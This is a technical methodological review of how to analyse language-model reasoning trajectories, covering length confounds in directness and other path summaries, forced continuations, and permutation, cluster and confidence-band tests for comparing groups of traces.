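Overall, 96.4% of continuations ended correctly, a loss of 3.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.2 to 5.2). But the 348 points are not all safe. If each continuation has a 10% chance of losing the answer, four continuations will still all keep it 66% of the time.

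The losses were concentrated in a few problems. At the 12 points where the original trace had ended wrong, only 47.9% of new continuations kept the correct answer, compared with 98.0% at the other points. A study of only the traces that had lost a correct answer would therefore greatly overestimate how often such losses happen. The original failures at those 12 points were also partly due to chance, since about half of the new continuations succeeded.

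The treatment of unfinished continuations also matters. In an earlier version of the experiment, Zhou and colleagues continued the same 12 prefixes for up to 4,096 more tokens but did not ask for an answer at the cap. They counted 16% of continuations as correct, while 76% reached the cap without answering. In a later version that did ask for an answer, 50% were correct. The versions also differed in other ways, but they attribute the 16% figure largely to unfinished continuations.

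Fresh continuations are also a useful check on average probe scores. Let $\Phi(t)$ be the exact probability, given the text up to token $t$, that the final answer will be correct. Zhou and colleagues point out that

$$E[\Phi(t+1) \mid \text{text up to } t] = \Phi(t),$$

because an exact forecast already takes into account everything that may happen later. If finished traces keep their outcome as 0 or 1, the average of $\Phi$ over all traces cannot rise or fall systematically. The survivor average still can, because traces that end correctly drop out of it.

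A trained probe's average score over all traces may still drift, either because the probe is inaccurate or because the hidden state it reads no longer contains information that was available earlier. Sampling continuations from a few dozen early and late prefixes shows whether the probe's score matches the share of correct endings at both times.

### Making a model reason past its ending

A researcher can observe scores past the point where a trace would naturally have ended by blocking the closing token or replacing it with text such as "Wait". This makes it possible to measure what the average score would be if no trace had ended. However, if the model would rarely have written the forced text itself, the hidden states may reflect the strange input more than the reasoning.

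Zhou and colleagues inserted text into traces that were still running. At 90 points where the model had a correct answer, they added a statement that an error had been found, along with a specific wrong answer. When the model then answered immediately, it was correct in 32.2% of cases and gave the suggested wrong answer in 64.4%. When it continued reasoning, its final answer was correct in 93.6% of cases, compared with 94.4% without the insertion. When the inserted text expressed doubt without naming an answer, 91.7% of immediate answers were correct, and there was no clear effect on final accuracy (+1.0 points, interval −1.0 to +3.1).

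Measurements taken right after forced text can therefore differ sharply from those taken later. A researcher who saw a probe score collapse after an inserted "Wait" might conclude that the model had abandoned its answer, when the model was about to return to that answer. To measure the effect of the insertion, researchers can insert the same text into traces that are still running and compare them with ordinary continuations from the same points. Trying several wordings shows how much the effect depends on the particular text.

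These tests provide little evidence about natural endings, because all the prefixes came from unfinished traces. At a natural ending, the model usually gives the closing token a high probability, so a forced continuation is likely to be less typical. A less intrusive method is to sample again from just before the closing token. If that token had a probability of 70%, about 30 of 100 new samples will continue without any forcing. If it was nearly certain, almost none will, and any score from beyond that point describes a model modified by forcing.

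## Single-number summaries that change with length

Many researchers avoid comparing whole curves by reducing each trajectory to a single number. The trajectories then don't need a common time scale or alignment, and the number can be used directly in a correlation or a classifier. *Geometry of Divergence* (2026), for example, describes the hidden states of AI agents by how sharply their path bends and how their variance changes over time. Both measures separate successful from failed episodes before they end. Using them to decide when an agent should reason more raised success on τ-Bench, a test of customer-service tasks, from 24.1% to 39.6%.

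Most single-number summaries depend on the length of the trace. If correct traces are shorter, such a summary can separate them from incorrect ones even when it contains no information beyond length.

### Directness and two simple models of a path

Directness compares how far a path gets with how far it travels. For hidden states $h(0), \dots, h(n)$, it is

$$D = \frac{\lVert h(n) - h(0) \rVert}{\sum_{t=1}^{n} \lVert h(t) - h(t-1) \rVert}.$$

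Directness is the displacement divided by the path length. It is 1 for a straight line and 0 for a path that returns to its start. The number of steps $n$ depends on the number of stored points, not tokens.

Suppose the path is a random walk, in which every step $v_t$ has length 1 and a random direction unrelated to the others. The squared displacement is

$$\Big\lVert \sum_t v_t \Big\rVert^2 = \sum_t \lVert v_t \rVert^2 + 2\sum_{s<t} v_s \cdot v_t.$$

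The first sum is $n$, and the second averages zero because the directions are unrelated. The displacement is therefore about $\sqrt{n}$, the path length is $n$, and directness is about $1/\sqrt{n}$. Directness falls from 0.10 at 100 steps to 0.05 at 400 and 0.025 at 1,600, although the walk follows the same rule throughout.

Researchers who study animal movement met this problem first. Benhamou warned in 2004 that directness, which ecologists call the straightness index, is unreliable for animals searching at random. Codling, Plank and Benhamou (2008), in *Random walk models in biology*, explain that it tends to zero as the number of steps grows, so paths are comparable only if they have similar numbers of steps. A tendency to keep going in the same direction doesn't change this. If the average cosine between successive steps is $c$, directness in a long walk is about

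$$\sqrt{\frac{1+c}{1-c}} \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

With $c = 0.5$, it is 1.7 times as high as in the simple random walk, but it falls at the same rate.

Directness is a good measure for animals heading towards a goal. If each step moves 0.1 in a fixed direction on average, directness is 0.14 at 100 steps, 0.11 at 400 and 0.10 at 1,600, so it approaches the average movement per step in that direction. For animals without a goal, Codling and colleagues recommend sinuosity, which is calculated from the average cosine between steps and the lengths of the steps. These are averages per step, so they don't drift as the path gets longer. The published formula is for movement in two dimensions and would need adapting for hidden states.

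Hidden states may also scatter independently around a fixed centre. Any two states are then equally far apart on average, whether they are neighbours or the first and last of the trace. The displacement is therefore about as long as one step, and directness is about $1/n$, or 0.010, 0.0025 and 0.0006 at the same three lengths.

Real paths can behave like a random walk over short lengths and like scatter around a fixed centre over long ones. If successive states vary around the centre with a correlation of 0.99, directness is 0.31 after 10 steps, close to the 0.32 of a random walk. After 1,000 steps it is 0.010, a third of the random-walk value, and from then on it falls as $1/n$.

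Other summaries also change with length in ways that depend on the process:

| Summary | Random walk | Hovering around a centre |
|---|---|---|
| Path length | Proportional to $n$ | Proportional to $n$ |
| Displacement | Grows as $\sqrt{n}$ | Does not grow |
| Directness | Falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$ | Falls as $1/n$ |
| Highest value of one coordinate | Grows as $\sqrt{n}$ | Grows slowly |
| Principal components needed for 90% of the variance | About 6 | Almost proportional to $n$ at first |
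| Average curvature | Does not change | Does not change |

The number of principal components is a simple measure of intrinsic dimension, meaning how many directions a path uses. A path with 10 recorded states can have at most 9 components, so short paths can't score high. Curvature at a point is one divided by the radius of the circle through three consecutive states. Averaging curvature over steps gives a summary that is stable across trace lengths but noisier in short traces.

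Directness also depends on the sampling interval. Keeping only every tenth state multiplies it by about 3 in a random walk and by 10 in a hovering path. Directness values from studies with different intervals are therefore not comparable.

### Do harder problems change the path?

Gjølbye and colleagues found that correcting for length reversed the correlation between difficulty and directness on programming problems. They used 500 problems each from competitive programming, mathematics and logic puzzles. They paired each of six reasoning models with an instruction-tuned model of the same family and size, using one instruction-tuned model twice.

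To measure difficulty on a continuous scale, they ran 32 models on the problems and fitted

$$P(\text{model } j \text{ solves problem } i) = \sigma(\theta_j - b_i),$$

where $\theta_j$ is the model's ability and $b_i$ is the problem's difficulty. The estimates had correlations of 0.42 to 0.56 with existing labels, such as the ratings of programming problems.

For each model and layer, they averaged directness and length over the traces of each problem, usually five, and fitted a regression:

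$$\bar{D}_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log \bar{N}_i + e_i.$$

The residual $e_i$ is the part of directness that the regression doesn't attribute to length. This procedure is called residualising. They then computed the rank correlation between difficulty $b_i$ and the residual. The table shows medians across models:

| Problems | Reasoning models, corrected | Instruction-tuned models, corrected |
|---|---|---|
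| Competitive programming | +0.41 | −0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.05 | −0.11 |
| Logic puzzles | +0.26 | +0.24 |

The reversal on programming problems, from a median of −0.73, occurred in all six reasoning models, so their paths on harder problems were more direct than the regression on length predicted. The pattern held at all five layers and among correct traces alone (+0.40), but was much weaker among incorrect ones (+0.10).

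In mathematics, correction mostly removes the correlation instead of reversing it. For R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the correlation goes from −0.54 to −0.03. On logic puzzles, models with and without reasoning training have similar positive correlations, so reasoning training can't explain them.

Much of the raw correlation between intrinsic dimension and problem difficulty can come from trace length. On programming problems, intrinsic dimension, measured as the number of components needed to explain 90% of the variance, had a median correlation of +0.65 with difficulty in reasoning models. Correcting for length reduced this to +0.18.

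Higher directness doesn't mean more straightforward reasoning, since a trace can evidently change strategy often and still have a relatively direct path. When language models labelled the sentences in the programming traces, changes of strategy and expressions of doubt were most closely associated with the corrected link between difficulty and directness. In R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, changes of strategy statistically accounted for 82% of that link and expressions of doubt for 98%.

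Two of the study's checks are weaker than they look. Gjølbye and colleagues shuffled the difficulty labels, and the real correlations on programming problems stood out from the shuffled ones. But shuffling also breaks the link between difficulty and length, so this check can't rule out a leftover effect of length. They also removed every direction from which a linear probe could read difficulty, and the correlation stayed at 0.483. On programming problems, this meant removing only three of 3,584 directions, which could hardly have changed the overall shape of the path.

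### Does the correction create the reversal?

The regression removes length from directness but not from difficulty. For ordinary linear correlations, with $\ell$ standing for log length, the corrected value is

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{bD} - r_{b\ell}\, r_{D\ell}}{\sqrt{1 - r_{D\ell}^2}}.$$

Removing length from difficulty as well would divide the corrected value by $\sqrt{1 - r_{b\ell}^2}$, where $r_{b\ell}$ is the correlation between difficulty and log length. If that correlation were 0.8, the corrected value would rise from 0.41 to 0.68. This division can't change the sign, so leaving length in difficulty did not cause the reversal. But length is a mediator, so the correction also removes any effect of difficulty that acts through length.

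The formula also suggests that the reversal concerns a small part of the variation in directness. For the correlation to go from −0.73 to +0.41, directness and log length would need a correlation of about −0.95 or stronger. Length would then explain roughly 90% or more of the variance in directness. This is only an approximation because the study used rank correlations. With so little variance left over, a small error in the shape of the regression line can change the result substantially.

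Suppose easy, medium and hard problems produce random walks of 100, 800 and 1,600 steps, and difficulty affects nothing else. Directness is then 0.100, 0.035 and 0.025. A regression of directness on log length predicts 0.099, 0.041 and 0.021, because it fits a straight line to a curved relationship. The residuals are +0.001, −0.005 and +0.004. Using residuals instead of raw directness changes the rank correlation with difficulty from −1 to +0.5, entirely because of the poor fit.

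Other regressions on the same three lengths would give:

| Regression | Random walk | Hovering around a centre |
|---|---|---|
| $D$ on $\log n$ | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| $D$ on $1/\sqrt{n}$ | Nothing left over | +0.5 |
| $\log D$ on $\log n$ | Nothing left over | Nothing left over |

The last regression works for both processes because $1/\sqrt{n}$ and $1/n$ are straight lines on logarithmic scales, with slopes of −0.5 and −1. Reporting the slope also helps show which process the data resemble.

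Gjølbye and colleagues tried all three regressions, as well as comparing problems within groups of similar length. They measured how well the results of each alternative agreed with those of the main method, where +1 is perfect agreement:

| Alternative to regressing $D$ on $\log N$ | Agreement for directness |
|---|---|
| $D$ on $1/\sqrt{N}$ | +0.96 |
| $\log D$ on $\log N$ | −0.003 |
| Groups of similar length | −0.62 |

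The first alternative agrees almost perfectly with the main method, but would share its error on a path that hovers. The other two give quite different results. Grouping by length also has a weakness. If lengths within a group differ by a factor of two, the directness of a random walk still differs by a factor of 1.4.

The study reports that the gap between reasoning and instruction-tuned models on programming problems persists under all four methods, though its size varies. It seems unlikely that all six reasoning models rank above all five others under every method. If the agreement figures compare rankings of the 11 models on programming problems alone, any two methods that both separated the groups this way would have an agreement of at least +0.5. If the figures combine several kinds of problem, the groups could still be fully separated under every method.

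A simple error of fit can leave the residuals correlated with length, as in the example with three lengths, where the rank correlation is still +0.5. Gjølbye and colleagues checked for this on programming problems and found little leftover correlation for directness, which is also evidence against such an error. They found a moderate negative correlation for another measure, the variability of curvature along the path, so its corrected correlation with difficulty (−0.52 in reasoning models) may be partly an effect of length.

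Averaging a problem's traces before correcting for length could add another bias. Suppose two random walks on the same problem have 100 and 1,600 steps. Their average directness is 0.063, but a walk of their average length, 850 steps, has a directness of 0.034. So problems with more variable trace lengths will seem unusually direct, and if harder problems have more variable lengths, this alone pushes the corrected correlation upwards. Correcting each trace before averaging avoids this bias.

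There is good evidence that length produces most of the raw correlation between difficulty and directness. It is less certain that harder programming problems make a reasoning model's path more direct, because that result depends on how one corrects for length.

### Other ways to correct for length

Residualising uses all the traces but requires correctly modelling how the summary changes with length. The alternatives either need weaker assumptions about that relationship or replace it with an explicit model of the trajectory.

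| Method | What it compares | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | Pairs of traces of nearly equal length | Drops traces without a partner |
| Stratifying | Traces within the same range of lengths | Leaves differences in length within each range |
| Fixed-length prefixes | The first 500 tokens, say, of every trace | Covers only the early part and drops shorter traces |
| Simulated paths | Each trace with random paths of the same length | Depends on the model for the random paths |

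Matching and stratifying, like the length balancing that Sun and colleagues used, need groups that overlap substantially in length. If nearly all hard problems have longer traces than nearly all easy ones, few comparisons remain. A regression would still give an estimate, but by extrapolating.

If every path is cut to the same number of initial steps, length has no mechanical effect on the summary. On programming problems, Gjølbye and colleagues found their corrected correlation already in the first 10% of each trace, but those prefixes still differ in length because the traces do.

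Researchers can also use fixed-length windows elsewhere in the trace. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) keeps a set number of confidence values from the end of each trace and pads shorter traces with values that the analysis ignores. Short traces still contribute fewer real values, so length can affect any summary that depends on the number of values. The study also slides a fixed-size window along the trace, which separates the effect of position from that of length if every window is full.

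Dividing by length is simpler, but it is right only for quantities that grow in proportion to length. *Diagnosing Harmful Continuation in Answer-Correct Long-CoT Training Traces* (2026) measures how far the hidden state moves between the ends of successive sentences, and reports both the raw distance and the distance per token. In a random walk with steps of length 1, the state moves about 3.2 over a 10-token sentence and 6.3 over a 40-token one, or 0.32 and 0.16 per token. The long sentence looks more active by raw distance and the short one by distance per token, so it is sensible to report both.

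Simulated paths make the assumption about the process explicit. A researcher can simulate a random walk by keeping the steps of a real trace and reversing the direction of each with probability one half, or simulate hovering by shuffling the order of the hidden states. Shuffling the steps is useless for directness, because their order affects neither the total length nor the end point.

Dividing the observed directness by the average over, say, 1,000 simulated paths makes it comparable across lengths. For example, with random walks as the simulated paths, the ratio is 1.6 both for a trace with 400 equal steps and a directness of 0.08 and for one with 1,600 equal steps and a directness of 0.04. If two groups differ when compared with random walks but not when compared with hovering paths, the conclusion depends on the simulation model, and both results belong in the report.

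### Predicting correctness from the path

Vilas, Yousefi and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Traces*, used three summaries to predict whether a trace would lead to a correct answer. They averaged the hidden states in each block of 500 tokens, giving $M$ points per trace. Let $v_m$ be the change from block $m-1$ to block $m$, and let $u$ be the change from the first block to the last. At each layer, the summaries are

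$$\text{Net} = \frac{\lVert u \rVert}{M}, \qquad \text{Cumulative} = \sum_{m=2}^{M} \lVert v_m \rVert, \qquad \text{Aligned} = \frac{1}{M-1} \sum_{m=2}^{M} \frac{v_m \cdot u}{\lVert v_m \rVert\, \lVert u \rVert}.$$

The final scores are averages over layers. Aligned change measures whether the individual steps point in the direction of the overall change $u$. If all steps have the same length, aligned change equals directness, because the steps add up to $u$.

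Vilas and colleagues generated five traces per problem with each of three reasoning models, on science questions, competition mathematics and route planning. Net, cumulative and aligned change had average AUROCs of 0.71, 0.74 and 0.73. Correct traces tended to have higher net and aligned change and lower cumulative change. Vilas and colleagues interpret this pattern as larger, more purposeful movement with less wandering.

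Length alone could produce the same pattern. The table gives the expected values for traces of 5,000 and 20,000 tokens if every step between blocks has length 1:

| Summary | Random walk, 10 blocks | Random walk, 40 blocks | Hovering, 10 blocks | Hovering, 40 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net change | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.025 |
| Cumulative change | 9 | 39 | 9 | 39 |
| Aligned change | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.026 |

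Shorter traces have higher net and aligned change and lower cumulative change under both models. If correct traces are shorter, as they often are, all three summaries will differ between correct and incorrect traces in the direction the study found. Traces that reach the cap of 31,768 tokens strengthen the effect, because they have the most blocks and often no answer.

The study controls for length in three ways. The first is to divide net change by the number of blocks. This overcorrects, because the displacement of a random walk grows only as the square root of the number of steps, and the displacement of a path that hovers around one point doesn't grow at all.

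The second is a rule that picks the shortest of the five answers to each problem. It was 1.4 percentage points less accurate on average than a majority vote, and Vilas and colleagues conclude that length alone is an unreliable guide. On the 30 mathematics problems, however, the rule ranged from 10 points worse than the vote to 10 points better, depending on the model, and 10 points is only three problems. The comparison is also uneven, because an answer chosen using the path summaries had to pass a tuned threshold, with the majority vote as a fallback, while the length rule had neither. Using the same procedure for length would be a fairer test.

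The rule also compares only traces of the same problem, whereas the AUROCs pool traces from different problems, and length can separate easy problems from hard ones. The study doesn't report an AUROC for length, which would be the most useful figure to add because length predicted correctness about as well as StALT did.

The third control is the most informative. The researchers recomputed net and cumulative change every 500 tokens, using only the text so far. All traces still running at a given point have the same number of blocks, so their eventual length can't directly affect the calculation. AUROCs above 0.6 appeared within the first 4,000 tokens, which is evidence that the paths already differ by then. However, the signal is weaker than in complete traces and may partly reflect the difficulty of the question.

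A further experiment addresses difficulty by choosing among traces of the same problem. After 2,000 tokens, a classifier used the path summaries to pick one of five traces to continue and stop the other four. This was about 2 points more accurate on average than a majority vote over five complete traces and used 61% fewer tokens. Stopping any four traces would save a similar number of tokens, but a single random trace is usually less accurate than a majority vote, so the accuracy is more impressive than the saving. If the classifier was trained and tested on different problems, the early path contains some information about which attempt will succeed, and comparing its choices with random ones would show how much.

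## Testing whether two groups of trajectories differ

A difference between two groups' average curves, or between their averages on a single-number summary, may be due to chance. Testing for this requires knowing how many independent observations the data contain. There are far fewer of these than tokens, and usually fewer than traces.

### How much independent evidence there is

A test should treat each trajectory as one observation, however many tokens it covers. It also has to allow for the similarity between traces of the same question. If each question has $m$ traces and the correlation between two traces of one question is $\rho$, the variance of the average is larger than for independent traces by a factor called the design effect:

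$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

With 200 questions, 8 traces per question and a correlation of 0.5 between traces of the same question, the design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.5 = 4.5. The 1,600 traces are equivalent to about 1,600/4.5 = 356 independent traces. Even with unlimited traces per question, the 200 questions would be equivalent to only 200/0.5 = 400 independent traces.

If two groups of this size come from different questions, a test at the 5% level that treats all traces as independent gives a false alarm about 36% of the time.

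Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which estimate the correlation from the data. For $n$ traces in total, the formula at token $t$ is

$$\text{SE}(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_i \Big(\sum_r \big(x_{ir}(t) - \bar{x}(t)\big)\Big)^2}.$$

The inner sum adds up the deviations of all traces of one question. If the deviations point in the same direction, the sum is large and so is the standard error. On a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points, three times the ordinary one of 0.44. On another reading test, the two were nearly equal (0.51 and 0.46). *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's 2026 finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

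When two models answer the same questions, pairing their scores by question cancels the shared variation. In an example with 164 programming problems, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives a standard error of about 4 percentage points for a paired comparison, and 1 to 2 points after averaging repeated answers to each problem.

The bootstrap over questions is an alternative to the formula. The researcher draws 200 questions with replacement from the original 200, so some repeat and others are left out, and takes every trace of each drawn question from both groups. Recomputing the difference between the curves for a few thousand draws shows how much it varies. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages, but it is useful for trajectories because no simple formula covers an analysis that includes smoothing or alignment.

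Error bars can also describe the wrong kind of variation. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* tests its StALT score within groups of similar length, with error bars that show the standard deviation across five runs on the same problems, not how much the result would change with different problems.

### What to shuffle

A permutation test estimates how large a difference chance alone would produce. The researcher computes a test statistic, then recomputes it after each of many random shuffles of the group labels. The p-value is the share of these arrangements, including the original, in which the statistic is at least as large as in the real data. With 1,000 shuffles, a p-value near 0.05 has a standard error of about 0.007, so a borderline result needs more shuffles.

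The shuffles have to produce data that would have been equally likely if the groups did not differ. The right scheme therefore depends on the comparison:

| Comparison | What to shuffle |
|---|---|
| Correct and incorrect traces | Outcome labels among the traces of each question |
| Two models on the same questions | The sign of each question's difference curve |
| Easy and hard questions | Difficulty labels of whole questions, with all their traces |

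In each case, the test shuffles whole trajectories, and each trajectory keeps its length and its reason for ending. Shuffling each token position separately would destroy the similarity between neighbouring tokens and make chance differences seem to span fewer tokens than they do.

For correct and incorrect traces, the statistic should also compare traces within each question. A question with six correct traces out of eight allows 28 arrangements of the labels, while one with eight correct traces allows only one and adds no information. Shuffling labels across questions would let the test pick up question difficulty, which accounted for most of what ordinary correctness probes detected in He and colleagues' data. Capped traces have no outcome yet, so they should not be labeled incorrect in the shuffle.

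To compare two models, the researcher averages each model's curves on each question, subtracts one average from the other, and multiplies each whole difference curve by +1 or −1 at random. *Dynamics of scene representations in the human brain* used the same method with 1,000 random sets of signs and one curve per participant. The method assumes that, without a real effect, each difference curve is as likely as the same curve with its sign flipped. With five questions, there are only 32 possible sets of signs, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 6.25%. A result at the 5% level needs at least six questions, and a sensitive test needs many more.

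Swapping individual traces between the two models within each question tests the hypothesis that the models behave identically on every question, which is stricter than the hypothesis that they don't differ on average. In the earlier regression example with 50 questions, the average difference had a standard error of 0.016 because the effect varied across questions. The swaps would give a standard error of only 0.007, so a researcher who used them to test for an average difference would get a false positive about 38% of the time.

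### Testing at many positions

A separate test at each of 100 positions gives many chances of a false alarm. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one at the 5% level is

$$1 - 0.95^{100} = 99.4\%.$$

Correlation between neighbouring positions in a trajectory lowers the chance of at least one false positive, but that chance usually stays far above 5%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. *Nonparametric statistical testing of EEG- and MEG-data* (Maris and Oostenveld, 2007) gives an example from brain recordings in which 600 time points reduce the level for each test to 0.00008. The correction ignores the correlation between positions, so it can miss real differences.

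Permutation avoids this because every shuffle preserves the correlation. In a maximum-statistic test, the researcher computes a t-value (the difference divided by its standard error) at each position after each shuffle and records the largest absolute value. A few thousand shuffles give a threshold that 95% of these maxima fall below. The difference is significant at any position where the absolute t-value from the unshuffled data exceeds that threshold.

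Maris and Oostenveld's cluster test looks for long differences instead of high peaks. It selects all positions where the t-value exceeds a threshold, joins neighbouring ones into clusters, adds up the t-values in each cluster, and keeps the largest sum. Repeating this after each shuffle shows how large a sum chance produces. A two-sided test forms clusters of positive and negative values separately. Here is an example with ten positions:

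| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t-value | 0.4 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 1.1 | −0.3 | 3.4 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 2.2 |

With a threshold of 2, the clusters are positions 2 to 4 (sum 7.8), position 7 (3.4) and positions 9 and 10 (4.3). Suppose the largest sum is below 6 in 95% of shuffles, and the highest single t-value is below 3.1 in 95% of shuffles. The cluster test is then significant because of positions 2 to 4, and the maximum-statistic test because of position 7. Each test is valid on its own, but a researcher who runs both and reports the one with the smaller p-value has a false-alarm rate above 5%.

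The threshold does not affect the cluster test's false-alarm rate as long as the researcher chooses it in advance, but it does change which differences the test can detect. With a threshold of 3, only position 7 in the example would remain, and the test could miss a weak difference that spans thousands of tokens.

### Why a cluster does not locate a difference

The cluster test supports the conclusion that the groups differ, but not that they differ from the first position of the cluster to the last. In *Cluster-based permutation tests of MEG/EEG data* (2019), Sassenhagen and Draschkow warned that researchers often misuse the test to claim when an effect starts or stops.

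*The Cluster Depth Tests* (Frossard and Renaud, 2021) explains why a significant cluster doesn't show that the groups differ at every position in it. All positions in a cluster share one sum, so a position without a real difference can become significant because its neighbours have one. Noise can also extend a cluster at either end or join two separate differences. Frossard and Renaud's test compares each position with positions equally far from the edge of chance clusters. This allows conclusions about single positions if the noise behaves similarly along the curve. The maximum-statistic test also allows such conclusions, but usually has less power.

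The apparent start and end of a difference also depend on the amount of data. FieldTrip's *How can I determine the onset of an effect?*, a guide from a software package for brain recordings, notes that the t-value grows with the square root of the number of observations. With reasoning traces, that number falls at later tokens because the shorter traces have ended. Suppose two models differ by an average of 0.05 at every token, and the differences on single questions have a standard deviation of 0.25. The t-value is then 2.8 with 200 questions and 1.4 with 50. It falls below 1.96 when fewer than about 96 questions are left, so the difference would seem to end there although it has not changed.

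### Intervals and confidence bands

Pini and Vantini (2015), in *Interval-wise testing for functional data*, developed a procedure for finding where curves differ. It runs a permutation test on every possible stretch of the time scale, using the average squared difference between the two mean curves:

$$T_I = \frac{1}{|I|}\int_I \big(\bar{x}_A(t) - \bar{x}_B(t)\big)^2\,dt.$$

Here $I$ is the stretch and $|I|$ is its length. Each position then gets the largest p-value among the stretches that contain it. With 50 positions there are 1,275 stretches, and the procedure also tests what is left of the curve after removing a stretch from the middle.

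Pini and Vantini applied this to a year of daily temperatures at 35 Canadian weather stations. A single test on the whole year found a difference between every pair of the four climate zones. The interval-wise test found that the Atlantic and Pacific zones differed only from 13 January to 16 March.

For any stretch where the groups do not differ, the chance of wrongly selecting it is at most 5%. The guarantee covers each stretch separately, so the chance of an error in at least one of several such stretches can be higher. The procedure can also miss brief differences. Every position belongs to the stretch that covers the whole curve, so no position can be significant unless the test on the whole curve is. A jump that lasts for 2% of the trace may be too small a part of the total to make that test significant.

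A few traces stuck in a loop can also distort the averages. *Robust domain selection for functional data via interval-wise testing* (2025) adapts the procedure to use statistics that are less affected by unusual curves. Researchers who can tolerate some wrongly selected positions in exchange for more power can instead use the method in *False Discovery Rate for Functional Data* (2019), which limits the expected share of the selected stretch where the groups do not differ.

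Confidence bands show the size of the difference as well as its position. An ordinary 95% interval at each token is the estimated difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. A simultaneous band replaces 1.96 with a larger number $u$, chosen so that the band contains the entire true curve in 95% of studies. The bootstrap over questions can supply $u$. For each draw, the researcher computes

$$\max_t \frac{|\hat{d}^*(t) - \hat{d}(t)|}{\text{SE}(t)},$$

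where $\hat{d}$ is the estimated difference in the real data and $\hat{d}^*$ the one in the draw. The value that 95% of these maxima stay below is $u$.

Liebl and Reimherr (2019), in *Fast and Fair Simultaneous Confidence Bands for Functional Parameters*, calculate $u$ without simulation, by counting how often random curves would cross the edge of the band. For normally distributed errors and a constant $u$ on a time scale from 0 to 1, the equation is

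$$1 - \Phi(u) + \frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{2\pi}\int_0^1 \tau(t)\,dt = 0.025,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\tau(t)$ measures how quickly the estimation error, in units of its standard error, changes along the curve. If the error never changes, the integral is 0 and $u$ is 1.96. If errors stay similar over about a fifth of the axis, the integral is about 5 and $u$ is 2.7. If they stay similar over only a twentieth, it is about 20 and $u$ is 3.1.

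The band can also vary in width so that each part of the time scale has its fair share of the false alarms. This is useful if the curves are much more jagged late in the trace. The method works without the covariance between distant positions, so it can handle curves recorded only in part. The curves must be smooth, which excludes raw token-level scores. In Liebl and Reimherr's simulations, bands from a parametric bootstrap, which simulates curves from an estimated covariance, gave too many false alarms in small samples.

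A band also helps interpret a comparison that finds no difference. If the researcher decided beforehand that differences smaller than 0.05 in either direction do not matter, and the whole band lies between −0.05 and 0.05, the data show that the curves are practically the same. If the band runs from −0.2 to 0.2, the study was too small to determine whether they are.

### Separating length, timing and height

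Maris and Oostenveld's null hypothesis is that the data in both groups come from the same distribution. For traces, the data include their lengths, so the test can reject the null hypothesis because of length alone. FieldTrip's *How NOT to interpret results from a cluster-based permutation test* gives the example that finding a difference between male and female bodies does not establish that their feet differ in size. Finding out what differs between two groups of traces requires a separate test for each possible difference.

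Trace length is the easiest property to test. For each question, the researcher subtracts one model's average length from the other's, then randomly flips the signs of these differences many times to see how large an average difference could arise by chance. If some traces hit the token cap, the same test can compare the average number of tokens used within the cap. The shares of correct, incorrect and unfinished traces need a separate comparison, because two models can use the same number of tokens but differ in these shares.

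Comparing timing between groups requires one number for each trace, such as the first token after which the score stays above 0.5 for 50 tokens. Bootstrapping over questions then gives a confidence interval for the difference between the groups. *Dynamics of scene representations in the human brain* used bootstrap intervals this way for onset and peak times. Some traces never meet the criterion, and the results should include their share in each group.

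A test of height should compare scores at matching positions on the same questions. Positions can be measured on an aligned time scale or in tokens from the start, as long as both groups still have traces at that token. To compare scores at equal length, the researcher can shuffle labels only among traces of the same question with similar lengths. Suppose a question has four short traces, three correct and one incorrect, and four long traces, one correct and three incorrect. Ordinary shuffling within the question allows 70 arrangements. Restricted shuffling allows 16, all of which preserve the link between length and outcome. Unlike residualising, restricted shuffling requires no formula for how scores depend on length, but the traces shuffled together must have nearly the same length.

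The same idea would improve the check in which Gjølbye and colleagues shuffled difficulty labels across all problems. Shuffling only among problems with similar average trace lengths would preserve most of the link between difficulty and length. The resulting correlations would show how much of the corrected effect could come from any remaining influence of length.

The mix of correct and incorrect responses in each group can also produce or hide a difference. In one experiment in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, Qwen3-4B received part or all of a worked solution in its prompt. With the full solution, the average StALT score was close to its level without any help, so a test on the overall averages would have missed that the score had fallen among both correct and incorrect responses. The averages were close only because more responses were correct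 with the full solution, and correct responses have higher scores.

Testing length, timing and height separately is itself a multiple comparison. The researcher can choose one as the main test in advance, or test each at about 1.7% (5%/3).

### Tests on whole curves

If it does not matter where the groups differ, a single test on the whole curve avoids the problem of testing at many positions. The simplest such test is the first step of interval-wise testing, with $I$ covering the full time scale. *Functional Modeling of Learning and Memory Dynamics in Cognitive Disorders* (2025) uses a whole-curve test to show that two groups differ, then interval-wise testing to find where.

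Squaring gives large differences extra weight. A difference of 0.1 along the whole curve contributes 0.1² = 0.01 to the statistic, and a difference of 0.3 over a tenth of the curve contributes 0.1 × 0.3² = 0.009, so the two are about equally easy to detect if the noise is the same throughout. *Functional Data Analysis* (2023) describes several alternatives, including one that multiplies every curve by a random function, adds up the result to get one number per curve, and compares those numbers between groups.

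Tests on mean curves miss differences in spread. Suppose every trace in one group has a constant score of 0.5, while half of the traces in the other score 0.2 and half score 0.8. The mean curves are identical. The energy distance detects the difference by comparing distances between traces:

$$2\,E\,d(X,Y) - E\,d(X,X') - E\,d(Y,Y').$$

Here $X$ and $X'$ are random traces from one group, $Y$ and $Y'$ are from the other, and $d$ is the distance between two curves. With the average absolute difference as $d$, the result is 2 × 0.3 − 0 − 0.3 = 0.3. It would be 0 if the groups had the same distribution. The shuffles work as before, and $d$ can also be a distance between sequences of complete hidden states.

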